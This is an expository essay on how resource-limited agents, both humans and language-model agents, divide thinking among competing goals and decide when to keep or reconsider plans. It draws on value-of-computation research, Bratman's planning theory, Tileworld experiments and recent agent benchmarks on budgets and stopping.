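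If she takes only the steps that add more than a set minimum, any minimum between 3 and 4 produces the best division. To find one, she could start with a guess of 5.5. At that minimum she would want two steps for the report and four for the chapter, which leaves two steps unused, so the minimum is too high. Once she has the right minimum, she can decide how many steps to spend on each goal without considering the other two. If each step added more than the one before, there might be no minimum at which she wanted exactly eight steps, and she would have to compare whole divisions instead.

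Deadlines can prevent an agent from dividing its thinking so that one more step is worth about the same on every goal, because thinking about a goal is useless after its deadline. If she has to settle the report's structure in the first 20 minutes, she can spend only two steps on it. The other six go to the chapter, for a total value of 64. A third step on the report would have added 4, while the last step on the chapter added only 3, but by then the report's deadline has passed. In such cases, thinking time is worth more before the early deadline than after it.

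### The regress

The researcher needs to know what each step of thought would add, but working that out also takes thought. Deciding how much thought to give that question takes still more, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by comparing whole programs from the outside, so the agent never has to justify its own computations. Somebody still has to find a good program, however, and a person like the researcher cannot wait for a designer to do it.

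She may do best not to work out the division. If finding the best division takes one of her eight steps, the remaining seven yield 61, which is still better than the 57 from a nearly even split. If it takes two steps, the remaining six yield only 56, so she would do better with the nearly even split.

A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald used a similar approximation in a search algorithm called DTA*. According to CogSci Summaries, the algorithm picks the position whose further examination has the greatest expected utility and stops when no further examination is worth the computation it takes.

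This shortcut fails when no single computation can change the choice but several together can. Suppose one option is certainly worth 10. Another has two unknown parts, each equally likely to add 8 or subtract 8, and each check of a part takes 0.5 off the agent's total. After one check, the second option is worth 8 or −8 on average, which is still less than 10, so an agent that looks one computation ahead stops without checking either part. But if it checked one part and, after a good result, the other, it would find an option worth 16 a quarter of the time. This would improve its choice by 1.5 on average, while the checks would take off an average of 0.75.

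Learned rules can correct this error. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) estimate the value of a computation by mixing its one-step value, which is usually too low, with the value of learning everything relevant, which is too high. Their program learns the best mixture from practice. In the example, the two values are 0 and 1.5, so an equal mixture gives 0.75, which exceeds the cost of the first check, and the agent makes the check. The method performed close to optimally on problems of when to stop thinking, how to divide thinking between competing options, and how to plan. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, even with the rule's own running time included.

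An agent can use the same approach to decide when to leave one problem for another. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes research on Protos, a program for medical decisions. Protos used incomplete knowledge of how well its methods usually performed to decide how much effort to spend on a problem before acting or turning to a different one.

An agent can learn a rule for how much to think about each goal without being able to prove that the rule is the best one. The rule only needs to work well enough to justify the effort it takes. A sceptic who wants every computation justified by another would still object. The practical weakness is that the rule may fail on problems unlike those the agent practised on.

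### Actions that serve several goals

Dividing effort is easy even among many goals if the goals are independent and returns diminish. An agent can divide 100 steps among ten goals in about 4.3 trillion ways, but it can find the best division by giving each step in turn to the goal where it adds the most. The problem becomes much harder when one action serves several goals, because the action's value then depends on what else the agent does.

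*The Computational Challenges of Pursuing Multiple Goals* (Reichman, Lieder and colleagues, 2018) represents this situation as a network that links each means to every goal it could help to achieve. The agent faces one of two well-known problems. In Set Cover, it looks for the smallest set of means that serves every goal. In Maximum Coverage, it tries to serve as many goals as possible with a fixed number of means.

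Suppose the researcher has six goals. A sabbatical would serve goals 1, 2, 3 and 4, a grant would serve 1, 2 and 5, and a new co-author would serve 3, 4 and 6. If she starts with the means that serves the most goals, she arranges the sabbatical and then still needs both the grant and the co-author, which together would have served all six goals. She would have seen that she didn't need the sabbatical if she had started with the goals that have the fewest means of serving them, since only the grant serves goal 5 and only the co-author serves goal 6.

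No known method solves these problems quickly on every network, and with 30 means there are about a billion combinations. The problems are much easier when the network is a tree, in which no chain of links leads back to its starting point. The agent can then work inward from the ends. If a goal has only one means, the agent must choose it, and if a means serves only one goal, the agent can ignore it when another means serves that goal too.

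Reichman and colleagues therefore predicted that people would choose better when the network resembled a tree. They also predicted a U-shaped relation between performance and the average number of links per means and per goal, with the worst performance at intermediate numbers. Choosing is probably easier at the extremes because the choices are nearly independent when there are few links, and almost any choice serves most of the goals when there are very many. Six behavioural experiments confirmed the predictions.

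This may explain some failures that people usually blame on weak self-control, low motivation or lack of skill. A capable and determined person may simply have goals whose means overlap awkwardly. The explanation does not establish how often that happens outside the laboratory. The abstract of the version published five years later, *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, makes the more modest claim that Set Cover and Maximum Coverage are related to problems that arise in pursuing several goals.

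### Limited attention and limited foresight

Actions can also serve one goal while harming another. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, Prystawski and colleagues asked people to manage a farm on an alien planet. Participants had ten rounds to bring five connected measures to target values by adjusting inputs such as nutrients and pesticides. Their score was

√(squared distance from the target at the end + 0.01 × total of the squared inputs),

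so lower scores were better. Prystawski and colleagues recruited 180 people and analysed the 111 who passed the attention checks and did not report misunderstanding the task.

They compared seven models. The optimal one plans all ten rounds with complete information about the connections. Another attends to everything but looks only one round ahead, and a third plans all ten rounds but ignores connections that aren't worth the effort of attending to them. Two models have both limits, and two serve as baselines. The table gives each model's median score and the estimated share of people it describes best.

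| Model | Share of people | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1% | 4.7 |
| Looks one round ahead | 36% | 126.7 |
| Ignores some connections | 27% | 94.4 |
| Both limits, in two versions | 29% | 164.6 and 263.0 |
| Adjusts inputs chosen at random | 5% | 459.9 |
| Does nothing | 2% | 514.8 |

People's median score was 116.0, about 25 times the optimal model's. They typically adjusted two inputs per round, while the optimal model adjusted all four. The size of their adjustments also varied much more from round to round than the model's did, as one would expect if they took large steps when far from the target and smaller ones later.

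People therefore differ greatly from the optimal model, but it is less clear that they make the best use of limited attention and foresight. The two baselines are weak, and a sensible rule of thumb, such as correcting whichever measure is furthest from its target, would have been a harder test. Prystawski and colleagues also estimated the step size and the cost of attention from the choices they were explaining, so the problem of freely chosen costs applies here too. Finally, the model with both limits wrongly predicted median scores of 137.9 in situations chosen to be easy and 169.8 in the others, whereas people scored about 117 in each.

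Participants whose choices fitted the model with limited attention (median 112.0) scored better than those whose choices fitted the model with limited foresight (median 161.6). Prystawski and colleagues suggest that it may be best to simplify the problem and then plan several steps ahead. This is plausible, but the people who simplified may just have been better at the task.

The farm only partly tests how people handle several goals. Its score combines all five measures at a fixed exchange rate, so participants never had to decide which goal mattered more or whether to give one up.

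### When language-model agents stop

AI agents built on language models pay for their thinking in tokens, and often for their actions as well. To stop at the right time, an agent needs some idea of what the rest of a task will cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability in five models on box-pushing puzzles, questions that require several searches, software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. They first recorded each model working without a budget. Then they replayed the recording up to each turn and asked the model for a range for the remaining cost, or a statement that it could not succeed. On software bugs, the results were as follows:

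| Model | Bugs fixed | Ranges that contained the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to do a task is largely separate from the ability to estimate its cost. The last column only weakly supports this, because a model's ranges will include the true cost more often if they are wider. Opus 4.7 came first on software bugs on a combined score that also penalises wide ranges.

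In all four environments, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, the models predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. An agent that makes this error will keep spending its budget on a task that will fail.

Even so, the models' judgments are good enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run whenever the model declared success impossible would save 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, and would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the agent's other tasks need the saved tokens. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that each take the same number of tokens, succeeds at 60, and stops its failed runs halfway. It saves enough tokens for 20 more attempts,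 or about 12 more successes, and may lose three or four of the original 60. If the agent has no other tasks, it saves only money.

Models can also learn to judge better. Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at predicting success in the box-pushing puzzle from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Its cost ranges improved less, containing the true cost 10.5 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a different kind of task, the models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score, as one would expect of a learned rule.

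Agents can also stop too early. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 business tasks out of smaller local goals, such as reconciling an invoice or repairing a device. They measured each task's size by the number of tokens a reference solution exchanged with its tools, which ranged from at most about 65,000 in the smallest group to about a million in the largest.

| Model | Local goals completed, smallest tasks | Local goals completed, largest tasks | Whole tasks completed, smallest | Whole tasks completed, largest |
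|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |

Part of this decline would occur even if agents handled every local goal equally well. Suppose an agent completes each goal it reaches with probability 0.99, but a failure blocks every later goal. With ten goals in a chain, it completes 95 per cent of them on average and the whole task 90 per cent of the time. With 100 goals, the figures are 63 and 37 per cent.

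Liu and colleagues examined unsuccessful runs in which the agent submitted a final answer. In the largest tasks, 54.0 per cent of these agents had completed less than a quarter of the local goals and still had more than half of their allowed tool calls left, compared with 2.4 per cent in the smallest tasks. A chain of failures does not explain why they gave up so early. The agents had no other use for the remaining calls, so any further attempt with a chance of success was worth making. Some of them may have been stuck, since agents also recovered less often from failed attempts in the larger tasks.

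An agent in *SkillHorizon* has many local goals but does not have to choose among them, because the whole task requires them all.

### Responding to prices and budgets

An agent that understands its budget should spend differently when the budget changes. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one question at a time and a list of actions, each with a set charge against the budget. A local search used 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. For 115 of the questions, an agent could find the answer only with deep research, which used about 322 units including the preliminary steps.

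GPT-5.4 never used deep research on these questions with a budget of 202 units, which was too few to complete the full path. It used the tool once with 370 units and three times with 644 units. In most runs, it made no tool calls.

On 72 other questions, a cheap search was enough. Here the models did spend more as the budget rose, but to little purpose:

| Model | Average spending with a budget of 90 | With 240 | With 480 |
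|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

At the smallest budget, Sonnet and Gemini used more units on average than they had. At the largest, Gemini used deep research on 19.4 per cent of questions that didn't need it. Wu and colleagues count this as waste because their measure of utility subtracts the units used by every action. If leftover units had no other use, using them for a second opinion would be harmless. GPT-5.4's avoidance of deep research is harder to defend, since without it the agent could only guess or abstain.

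Four other agents, which worked through command-line tools, answered far more questions correctly. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 did best, answering 65.1 per cent correctly, compared with 24.0 per cent for the best of the three models above. But the experimenters did not use the same price list to record what these four agents spent, so their results show only how often they succeeded.

Developers can train a separate program to decide how much a model should think, rather than expecting the model to judge this itself. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small controller to decide before each action whether an agent should reason briefly or at length. In their tests on everyday apps and on memory, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for at most 20 rounds, with an allowance of 128 tokens for brief reasoning or 1,024 for long reasoning in each round. If every allowance counted in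 full against the total, an agent that ran for all 20 rounds could reason at length in only six of them.

To train the controller, Yan and colleagues restored the same moment in a task twice, allowed short reasoning once and long reasoning once, and let both runs continue to the end under the same policy. The controller learned to predict the difference in final quality and in total processing. It then allows long reasoning when

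predicted gain in quality + 0.05 × predicted saving in processing − p₁ × O − p₂ × H ≥ 0.

O measures how much of the remaining budget the longer allowance would use, scaled by the share of rounds still to come. H measures how far the agent would then be from having enough tokens for short reasoning in every later round. The weights p₁ and p₂ are learned. O is 0.10 at the start and 0.39 with 2,048 tokens and ten rounds left, so long reasoning then needs a larger predicted gain.

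This applies the common-price rule to the steps of one task, with a price that rises when tokens are scarce. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the same agent under three policies, and by the best competing method.

| Test | Always short | Always long | Learned prices | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 44.5 |
| Memory, vector | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 | 49.7 |
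| Memory, summary | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 63.9 |
| Programming | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| Customer service | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

The agent beats the competing methods on the memory tests even when it always reasons briefly, so most of its large advantage there comes from features other than the learned prices. The prices add a few points at most over the better fixed policy, and on one memory test they do worse than always reasoning at length. They do more to reduce token use. In programming, the agent solved 93 problems with the learned prices, compared with 92 when it always reasoned at length, and used about half as many tokens.

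The level of the prices seems to matter. Success on the vector memory test fell from 81.3 to 72.9 per cent when Yan and colleagues halved the learned prices, and to 76.1 per cent when they doubled them. But they fitted the memory controllers on only 24 pairs of runs, so another set of pairs might have produced noticeably different prices.

### Choosing what to invest in

In *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), an agent must divide a limited resource among different kinds of problem, which brings this test closer to a choice among several goals. The agent sees 60 numerical problems of eight types, one at a time. It can write at most three reusable scripts, and each script solves the current problem and every later one of the same type. Three types make up 85 per cent of the problems on average, but the agent does not know which. If it waits until a type appears a second time before writing a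 script, it loses one point but is less likely to waste a script on a rare type.

Wang and Xu gave models the same sequences in four forms. In the first, the problems were coloured balls, and the model could keep up to three colours. In the second, the model saw the real problems but only had to claim a type. In the third, it had to write code to make a claim, though the code did not affect its score. In the fourth, it had to write scripts that worked. The table shows the share of each model's commitments that were to a type it had just seen for the first time.

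| Model | Balls | Claims | Claims with code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

For an agent that doesn't know how common each type is, committing at first sight can be almost as good as waiting for a second appearance. Wang and Xu calculate that if every mix of frequencies were equally likely, committing at once would earn 36.7 points on average and waiting would earn 37.0. In the sequences they used, the gap is wider, at 34.6 points for committing and 43.0 for waiting, partly because they made sure that a rare type always appeared among the first three problems.

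Opus 4.8's inconsistency is more informative, since it waited when it saw balls but not when it had to write scripts. In its reasoning about balls, it discussed how often each colour had appeared. When writing scripts, it immediately started solving the current problem and mentioned the budget only when little was left. Wang and Xu suspect that the cause is training on unrelated coding problems, where a script written for one problem is never useful for the next. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might have done better with it on.

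Wang and Xu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on an abstract version of the task that used coloured balls. Its rate of committing at first sight fell from 74 to 6 per cent, and it did equally well with coins and arrows. But on the real task, with numerical problems instead of balls, it committed early about as often as the untrained model. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide which scripts are worth writing and another write them.

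### Competing deadlines

None of these five studies gives an agent separate goals with different deadlines. *BAGEN*, *EcoAgent-Bench* and *PORA* each set one goal at a time, often with many steps. Wang and Xu cite another study from 2026, *On time, within budget*, in which models divide computing power among parts of a single workflow with a deadline and a budget. That study doesn't address the researcher's problem of whether to stop thinking about the report to make time for the book.

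Experimenters could test this with the common-price rule. They would first run an agent on each of three tasks alone, with budgets of various sizes, to measure how much each extra thousand tokens improves its performance. They would then give it all three tasks with one shared budget and three deadlines, and compare its division of the tokens with the best division according to those measurements. Measuring the value of thinking beforehand would prevent anyone from excusing a poor division by choosing the costs of thinking afterwards.

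## When to keep a plan and when to reconsider it

An agent can also save thinking by not reopening questions it has already settled. If the researcher decided last month to write her next chapter on topic A, she doesn't have to compare the topics again every morning. But she decided with the information she had then, and a better topic may have turned up since.

### Why limited agents need plans

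The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why anyone forms intentions for the future instead of deciding everything at the last moment, and he gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, which an agent may not have when it needs to act, so it helps to decide in advance. An agent also has to coordinate with other people and with its own later actions. The researcher can sensibly book a March trip to an archive only if she expects to still be working on topic A then.

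Most plans leave much undecided. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. His intention makes that question worth thinking about. The way he gets there also has to fit with his other plans. He is meeting a friend in the afternoon, so he can ignore the afternoon limousine and only has to compare the taxi and the bus.

Ruling out options in this way can save a lot of work. Suppose the researcher has ten half-days in a week and five possible uses for each, which makes about 9.8 million schedules. If she has committed four half-days, only 15,625 schedules are left. Plans also protect her distant goals. If she has set aside Thursday mornings for the book and someone proposes a meeting then, she looks for another time without asking whether one morning's writing is worth more than the meeting.

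An agent gets these benefits only if her plans stay settled most of the time. Bratman therefore accepts that it will often be reasonable for her to carry out a plan that she would reasonably have dropped if she had reconsidered it.

### The filter and the override

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes ways of completing the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options in response to changes in the agent's surroundings. A filter then removes every option that conflicts with a current plan, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, so it may be crude. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place.

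A second mechanism, the override, works alongside the filter. It contains a set of conditions under which the agent will consider an option that conflicts with its plan. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the plan and may still keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank screen by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube along. Six things might then happen:

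| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | What reconsidering does, or would have done | Was that the right call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Replaces an expensive repair with a turn of a knob | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Leads to a slightly better repair, but takes more time than that is worth | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Leaves the plan unchanged | No |
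| There is a spare tube of an inferior kind | No | Would have left the plan unchanged | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy | No | Would have been worth the time | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would hold up important work | No | Would not have been worth the time | Yes |

An agent is called cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it does not. If the override, the mechanism that triggers reconsideration, is more sensitive, the agent wastes more time on reconsideration that isn't worthwhile. If it is less sensitive, the agent misses more cases where reconsidering would have been worthwhile. No setting avoids both errors. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an override that could always predict the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

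### When reconsidering is worth its cost

An agent can use the value of computation to decide whether to reconsider a plan, by comparing the time it expects to save with the time reconsidering would take. Suppose the researcher would need a day to compare her chapter topics again, with a 5 per cent chance of finding a change of topic that saves her five days. The expected saving is a quarter of a day, which is less than the day she would spend, so she should keep her current topic. Reconsidering would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 20 per cent.

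A cue that takes little effort to check can change whether a plan is worth reconsidering. Suppose a colleague has an 80 per cent chance of sending a worried email if the plan is bad, and a 10 per cent chance if it is sound. If she gets such an email, the chance that she should change her topic rises from 5 to about 30 per cent. The expected saving is then 1.5 days, so she should reconsider. An override that responds to every such email is therefore better than ignoring them all, even though about 70 per cent will be false alarms.

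But working out even this much takes effort. Bratman thinks someone who regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate would get hopelessly tangled up. People mostly rely on habits of noticing problems, which he judges by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run. A reasonable habit will sometimes lead someone to keep a plan they should have changed.

### The Tileworld experiments

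In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld, a simulated world for testing such policies. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a number of points, and holes appear and disappear while the agent works. The agent picks a hole, forms a plan to fill it, and has to decide whether to switch when another appears.

Cariani describes how their agent did this. Its override let a new hole through if it was worth at least a certain number of points more than the current one. In the more sophisticated of two versions, the agent then deliberated by estimating a value for each hole:

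value = points / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles needed).

Suppose the agent is two squares from a hole worth 30 points, which needs one tile from the square next to it. The hole's value is 30/(2 + 2) = 7.5. A hole worth 60 points then appears four squares from the agent, and it needs two tiles that are each three squares from it. If the override requires a difference of more than 20 points, the agent deliberates about the new hole. But the new hole's value is only 60/(4 + 12) = 3.75, so the agent keeps its plan and has wasted the time it spent deliberating.

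The original Tileworld was a poor test of whether filtering is worthwhile, because a filter could not save the agent much deliberation. Pollack acknowledges in a later paper, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, that the agent had very little to deliberate about, since the only goal was to fill holes and a hole earned the same points however the agent filled it.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation in which an agent fills a hole by walking to it. They compared a cautious agent, which reconsidered its plan at every time step, with a bold one, which reconsidered only after completing its plan, and with agents in between. They measured each agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it collected. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time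 reconsidering, and the cautious one did better when the world changed very fast. They also varied how long planning took, which matters most to cautious agents because they plan most often.

Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The agent now also had to maintain its fuel and stockpile tiles, and it earned more points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The least committed agent always stopped to consider any change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

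The most committed agent had the higher average effectiveness at every rate of change. Its advantage was small in the slowest worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. In slow worlds few new options arise, so a filter has little to remove and the agent has plenty of time to consider those that do. In faster worlds a filter saves more thinking, but missed opportunities matter more because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest setting, where scores varied too much between trials to show a small advantage, or at the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack also found that more commitment brought no further improvement beyond a certain point.

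Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents do better than bold ones in fast-changing worlds, while Pollack found no world in which they did. The time that checking takes may explain the difference. Suppose that each new target is ten steps away and has a fixed chance of vanishing in each unit of time. A bold agent walks all ten steps before it looks. A cautious agent checks after every step and turns to a new target if the old one has gone. The table shows how many targets each agent would reach in 1,000 units of time if a step takes one unit.

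| Agent | 1% chance of vanishing | 20% chance of vanishing |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 11 |
| Cautious, with checks that take 0.1 units | 86 | 19 |
| Cautious, with checks that take 0.5 units | 61 | 7 |
| Learns at no cost when its target vanishes | 95 | 24 |

A cautious agent does better than a bold one only when the world changes quickly and checking the plan takes little time. When checking takes a long time, the bold agent does better whether the world changes quickly or slowly. Pollack's most committed agent also came out ahead, but unlike Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent, it had an override that let it respond to important changes.

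The best agent in the example is in the last row and reconsiders only when something relevant happens. Cariani argues for such overrides over policies of reconsidering at fixed intervals, because the passage of time is not itself a reason to change a plan. It is hard, however, to find a condition for reconsidering that works outside one game. If an override compares only points, an agent that needs ten more points to reach a target will ignore a nearby ten-point hole and keep walking to a distant one worth fifty. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would avoid this mistake, but it would take nearly as much thought as deliberation. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough on any one dimension the agent can assess with almost no effort, which in Tileworld might be points or closeness.

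These experiments support the first of Bratman's two reasons for planning, that deliberation takes time, but they hardly test the second. The Tileworld agent has no partners who rely on it and no project that takes years, so when it changes its plan, it loses little more than the steps it has already taken.

### Can a decision create a reason?

Some philosophers doubt that making a plan can change what one should do. Suppose the researcher has no good reason to write about topic A but decides to anyway. If her decision gave her a reason, she could make any project reasonable just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection.

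Bratman replies that an intention provides what he calls a framework reason, rather than an ordinary reason to be added to the merits of the topic. A framework reason affects which questions she should think about and which options she can ignore. Its force comes entirely from how much planning in general helps her get what she wants, so forming an intention does not make a bad decision good. It is reasonable to act on an intention only if it was reasonable to form it and has been reasonable not to reconsider it since.

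Richard Holton gives a related answer for resolutions, the intentions that people form because they expect to be tempted. In his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he argues that temptation often distorts people's judgment. Someone who has resolved to write in the mornings may come to believe, at nine o'clock, that today is a sensible day to skip. She can be rational to stick to her resolution without reconsidering it, even though she would change her mind if she did. The resolution helps her avoid weighing her reasons for writing when she would weigh them badly, though it doesn't add to those reasons.

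On his account, a resolution consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to let temptation interfere. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. This is a good objection to the idea that the second intention protects the first, but it does not weaken the case for not reconsidering. If her judgment at nine o'clock is unreliable, she still has a reason not to rely on it, though she may need more than a resolution to keep to her plan, such as a friend waiting at the library.

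Others accept that decisions create reasons. Smith (2016) calls the bootstrapping objection a dogma that philosophers should give up. *Resolutions provide reasons* (2021) argues that a resolution provides a second-order reason, which bears on how to treat one's other reasons, and that this account avoids the objection. In practice, this is close to Bratman's view, because on both views a resolution affects how an agent deliberates but doesn't make the chosen option any better.

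### Is it a sunk-cost error?

People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they continue with something because of what they have already spent on it and cannot get back. Suppose the researcher has spent 12 weeks on her chapter and needs 15 more. A chapter on another topic would be just as good and take 10 weeks. If she carries on because she doesn't want to waste the 12 weeks, she will finish 5 weeks later than if she had switched.

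Bratman's theory gives no weight to the 12 weeks. It does count the time that reconsidering would take and the disruption to other plans she has since built around the chapter, because both are still to come. If reconsidering would take a week and rearranging the archive trip and her co-author's work would take three, switching still saves a week. If the rearranging would take five weeks, she should carry on, though someone who knew only about the 12 weeks might wrongly accuse her of the fallacy.

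A habit of keeping plans is harder to defend. If the habit is justified because it usually works, it is not obvious why an agent should follow it when it clearly doesn't. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the same complaint about moral rules, and called keeping a rule "rule-worship" when breaking it would plainly do more good. Bratman replies that his theory doesn't require this. Under his theory, an agent must reconsider if it is obvious to her that she would do better to, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgment. Temptation is presumably such a reason, so the theory is compatible with Holton's resolutions.

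Edward McClennen wants agents to be more resolute than this. He uses a puzzle in which a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she truly intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill but do no lasting harm, and the money arrives in the morning, before she has to drink. By the afternoon she gains nothing by drinking, so an agent that always does what is best from then on will not drink. Because it knows this at midnight, it can't form the intention and never gets the money. McClennen recommends a policy of carrying out such plans even when the agent no longer gains by doing so. Bratman rejects the policy as unreasonable for someone who wants a justification for her actions as well as her habits.

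The agent that plans every day to start work tomorrow has a similar problem, because each morning its present preferences obviously favor playing. Bratman's rule for obvious cases does not help this agent, but McClennen's would. Bratman suggests that McClennen's approach may suit the designer of an artificial agent, who only has to choose the policy that works best overall, without having to persuade the agent on each occasion.

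Doody argues in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that it can be reasonable to continue a project because of what one has already put into it, since people reasonably care whether others can tell a story of their lives in which their efforts were not in vain. If the researcher cares about this, finishing the chapter would give her something she now wants, which she should weigh against the five weeks. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) observes that keeping to a past decision can create stability. This is a reason to be someone who keeps to decisions, and it would apply equally to a plan she had not yet put anything into.

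### If reconsidering were almost free

Pollack and Ringuette noted that an agent may not need a separate filter if its deliberation is extremely simple. Such an agent can compare all its options from scratch at every moment, so it never misses a good one. Cariani agrees, but doubts that deliberation will be this simple for open-ended activities, such as choosing when to change the subject of a conversation or completing a half-written script.

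Even if deliberation took no time or effort, agents would still need to coordinate. Bratman's example is an arrangement to meet for lunch. Suppose the lunch is worth 10 to each of two friends, but if one doesn't turn up, the other wastes a long journey and loses 40. Three times in ten, one of the friends gets an alternative offer worth 12. If she reconsiders each time and takes the better offer, the other friend can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 from agreeing to lunch, so he stops agreeing. She then gets only the alternative offers, worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 on average, whereas she would get 10 if he knew that she kept her appointments.

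A guest who accepts an invitation might do as well without any commitment if, each time she considered cancelling, she counted the effect on future invitations. But this works only if there will be future invitations and her host will find out why she cancelled. When neither is true, he has to believe in advance that she will turn up even if something better appears, and reducing the effort she needs to think through her options does nothing to convince him.

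## What greater capability is predicted to change

An agent can become more capable by deliberating with fewer resources, but also by carrying out its plans faster, predicting the results of its actions more accurately, or remembering more. These improvements have different effects in the models, and some of the effects oppose each other, so predicting how a more capable agent will behave requires knowing which of its abilities have improved.

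### Faster work

The researcher could not sustain all three of her laboratory, course and journal, because holding them steady would have taken 108 per cent of her time. Suppose she now gets twice as much done in a week, but neglect does the same damage as before.

| Activity | Weekly gain with attention | Weekly loss without | Time needed to hold it steady | Time it gets if she puts out fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
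| Laboratory | 6 | 1 | 14% | 23% |
| Course | 4 | 2 | 33% | 44% |
| Journal | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% |

Holding everything steady now takes 68 per cent of her time. By the growth formula for putting out fires, the three activities rise together by 0.324/0.510, or about 0.64 points a week, instead of falling by 0.1. She no longer has to choose one to give up. Working 14 per cent faster, rather than twice as fast, would have been enough to stop the decline. A small gain in speed can completely change what an agent is able to keep up if it is near this threshold, while even a large gain may change very little far from it.

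The effect on deadlines is similar. In the week when a colleague's favour made her miss two deadlines, she had seven days of work to do. At twice the speed, the work takes three and a half days, and if she does it in order of deadline, she finishes at noon on Thursday. Working in order of deadline is the simplest rule, and it is then good enough, so she never has to decide whether the favour matters more than the review.

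If returns diminish, an agent that works faster also spreads its effort over more goals. When she had ten hours, she did best to spend them all on the report and the book and leave her files untidy. If she does everything twice as fast, she should spend about 5.6 hours on the report and the book together, and the other 4.4 on the files. If returns are constant, she should still spend the whole day on the report, because an hour on either the report or the book is worth twice as much as before.

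Agents seldom improve at everything equally. Suppose someone who divides her time between a report and a book should give the report four fifths of it. If she becomes twice as fast at the report alone, its share should rise to eight ninths, but only because she can always improve the report further. If the report were a fixed piece of work, she would finish it in half the time and have the rest for the book.

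Greater speed can turn an agent toward the goal with the nearer deadline. In Ballard and colleagues' model, an agent with two goals that each need 30 weeks of work prefers the one due in 30 weeks to the one due in 20, because it is unlikely to meet the earlier deadline. If it works twice as fast, each goal needs 15 weeks, and it switches to the one due in 20.

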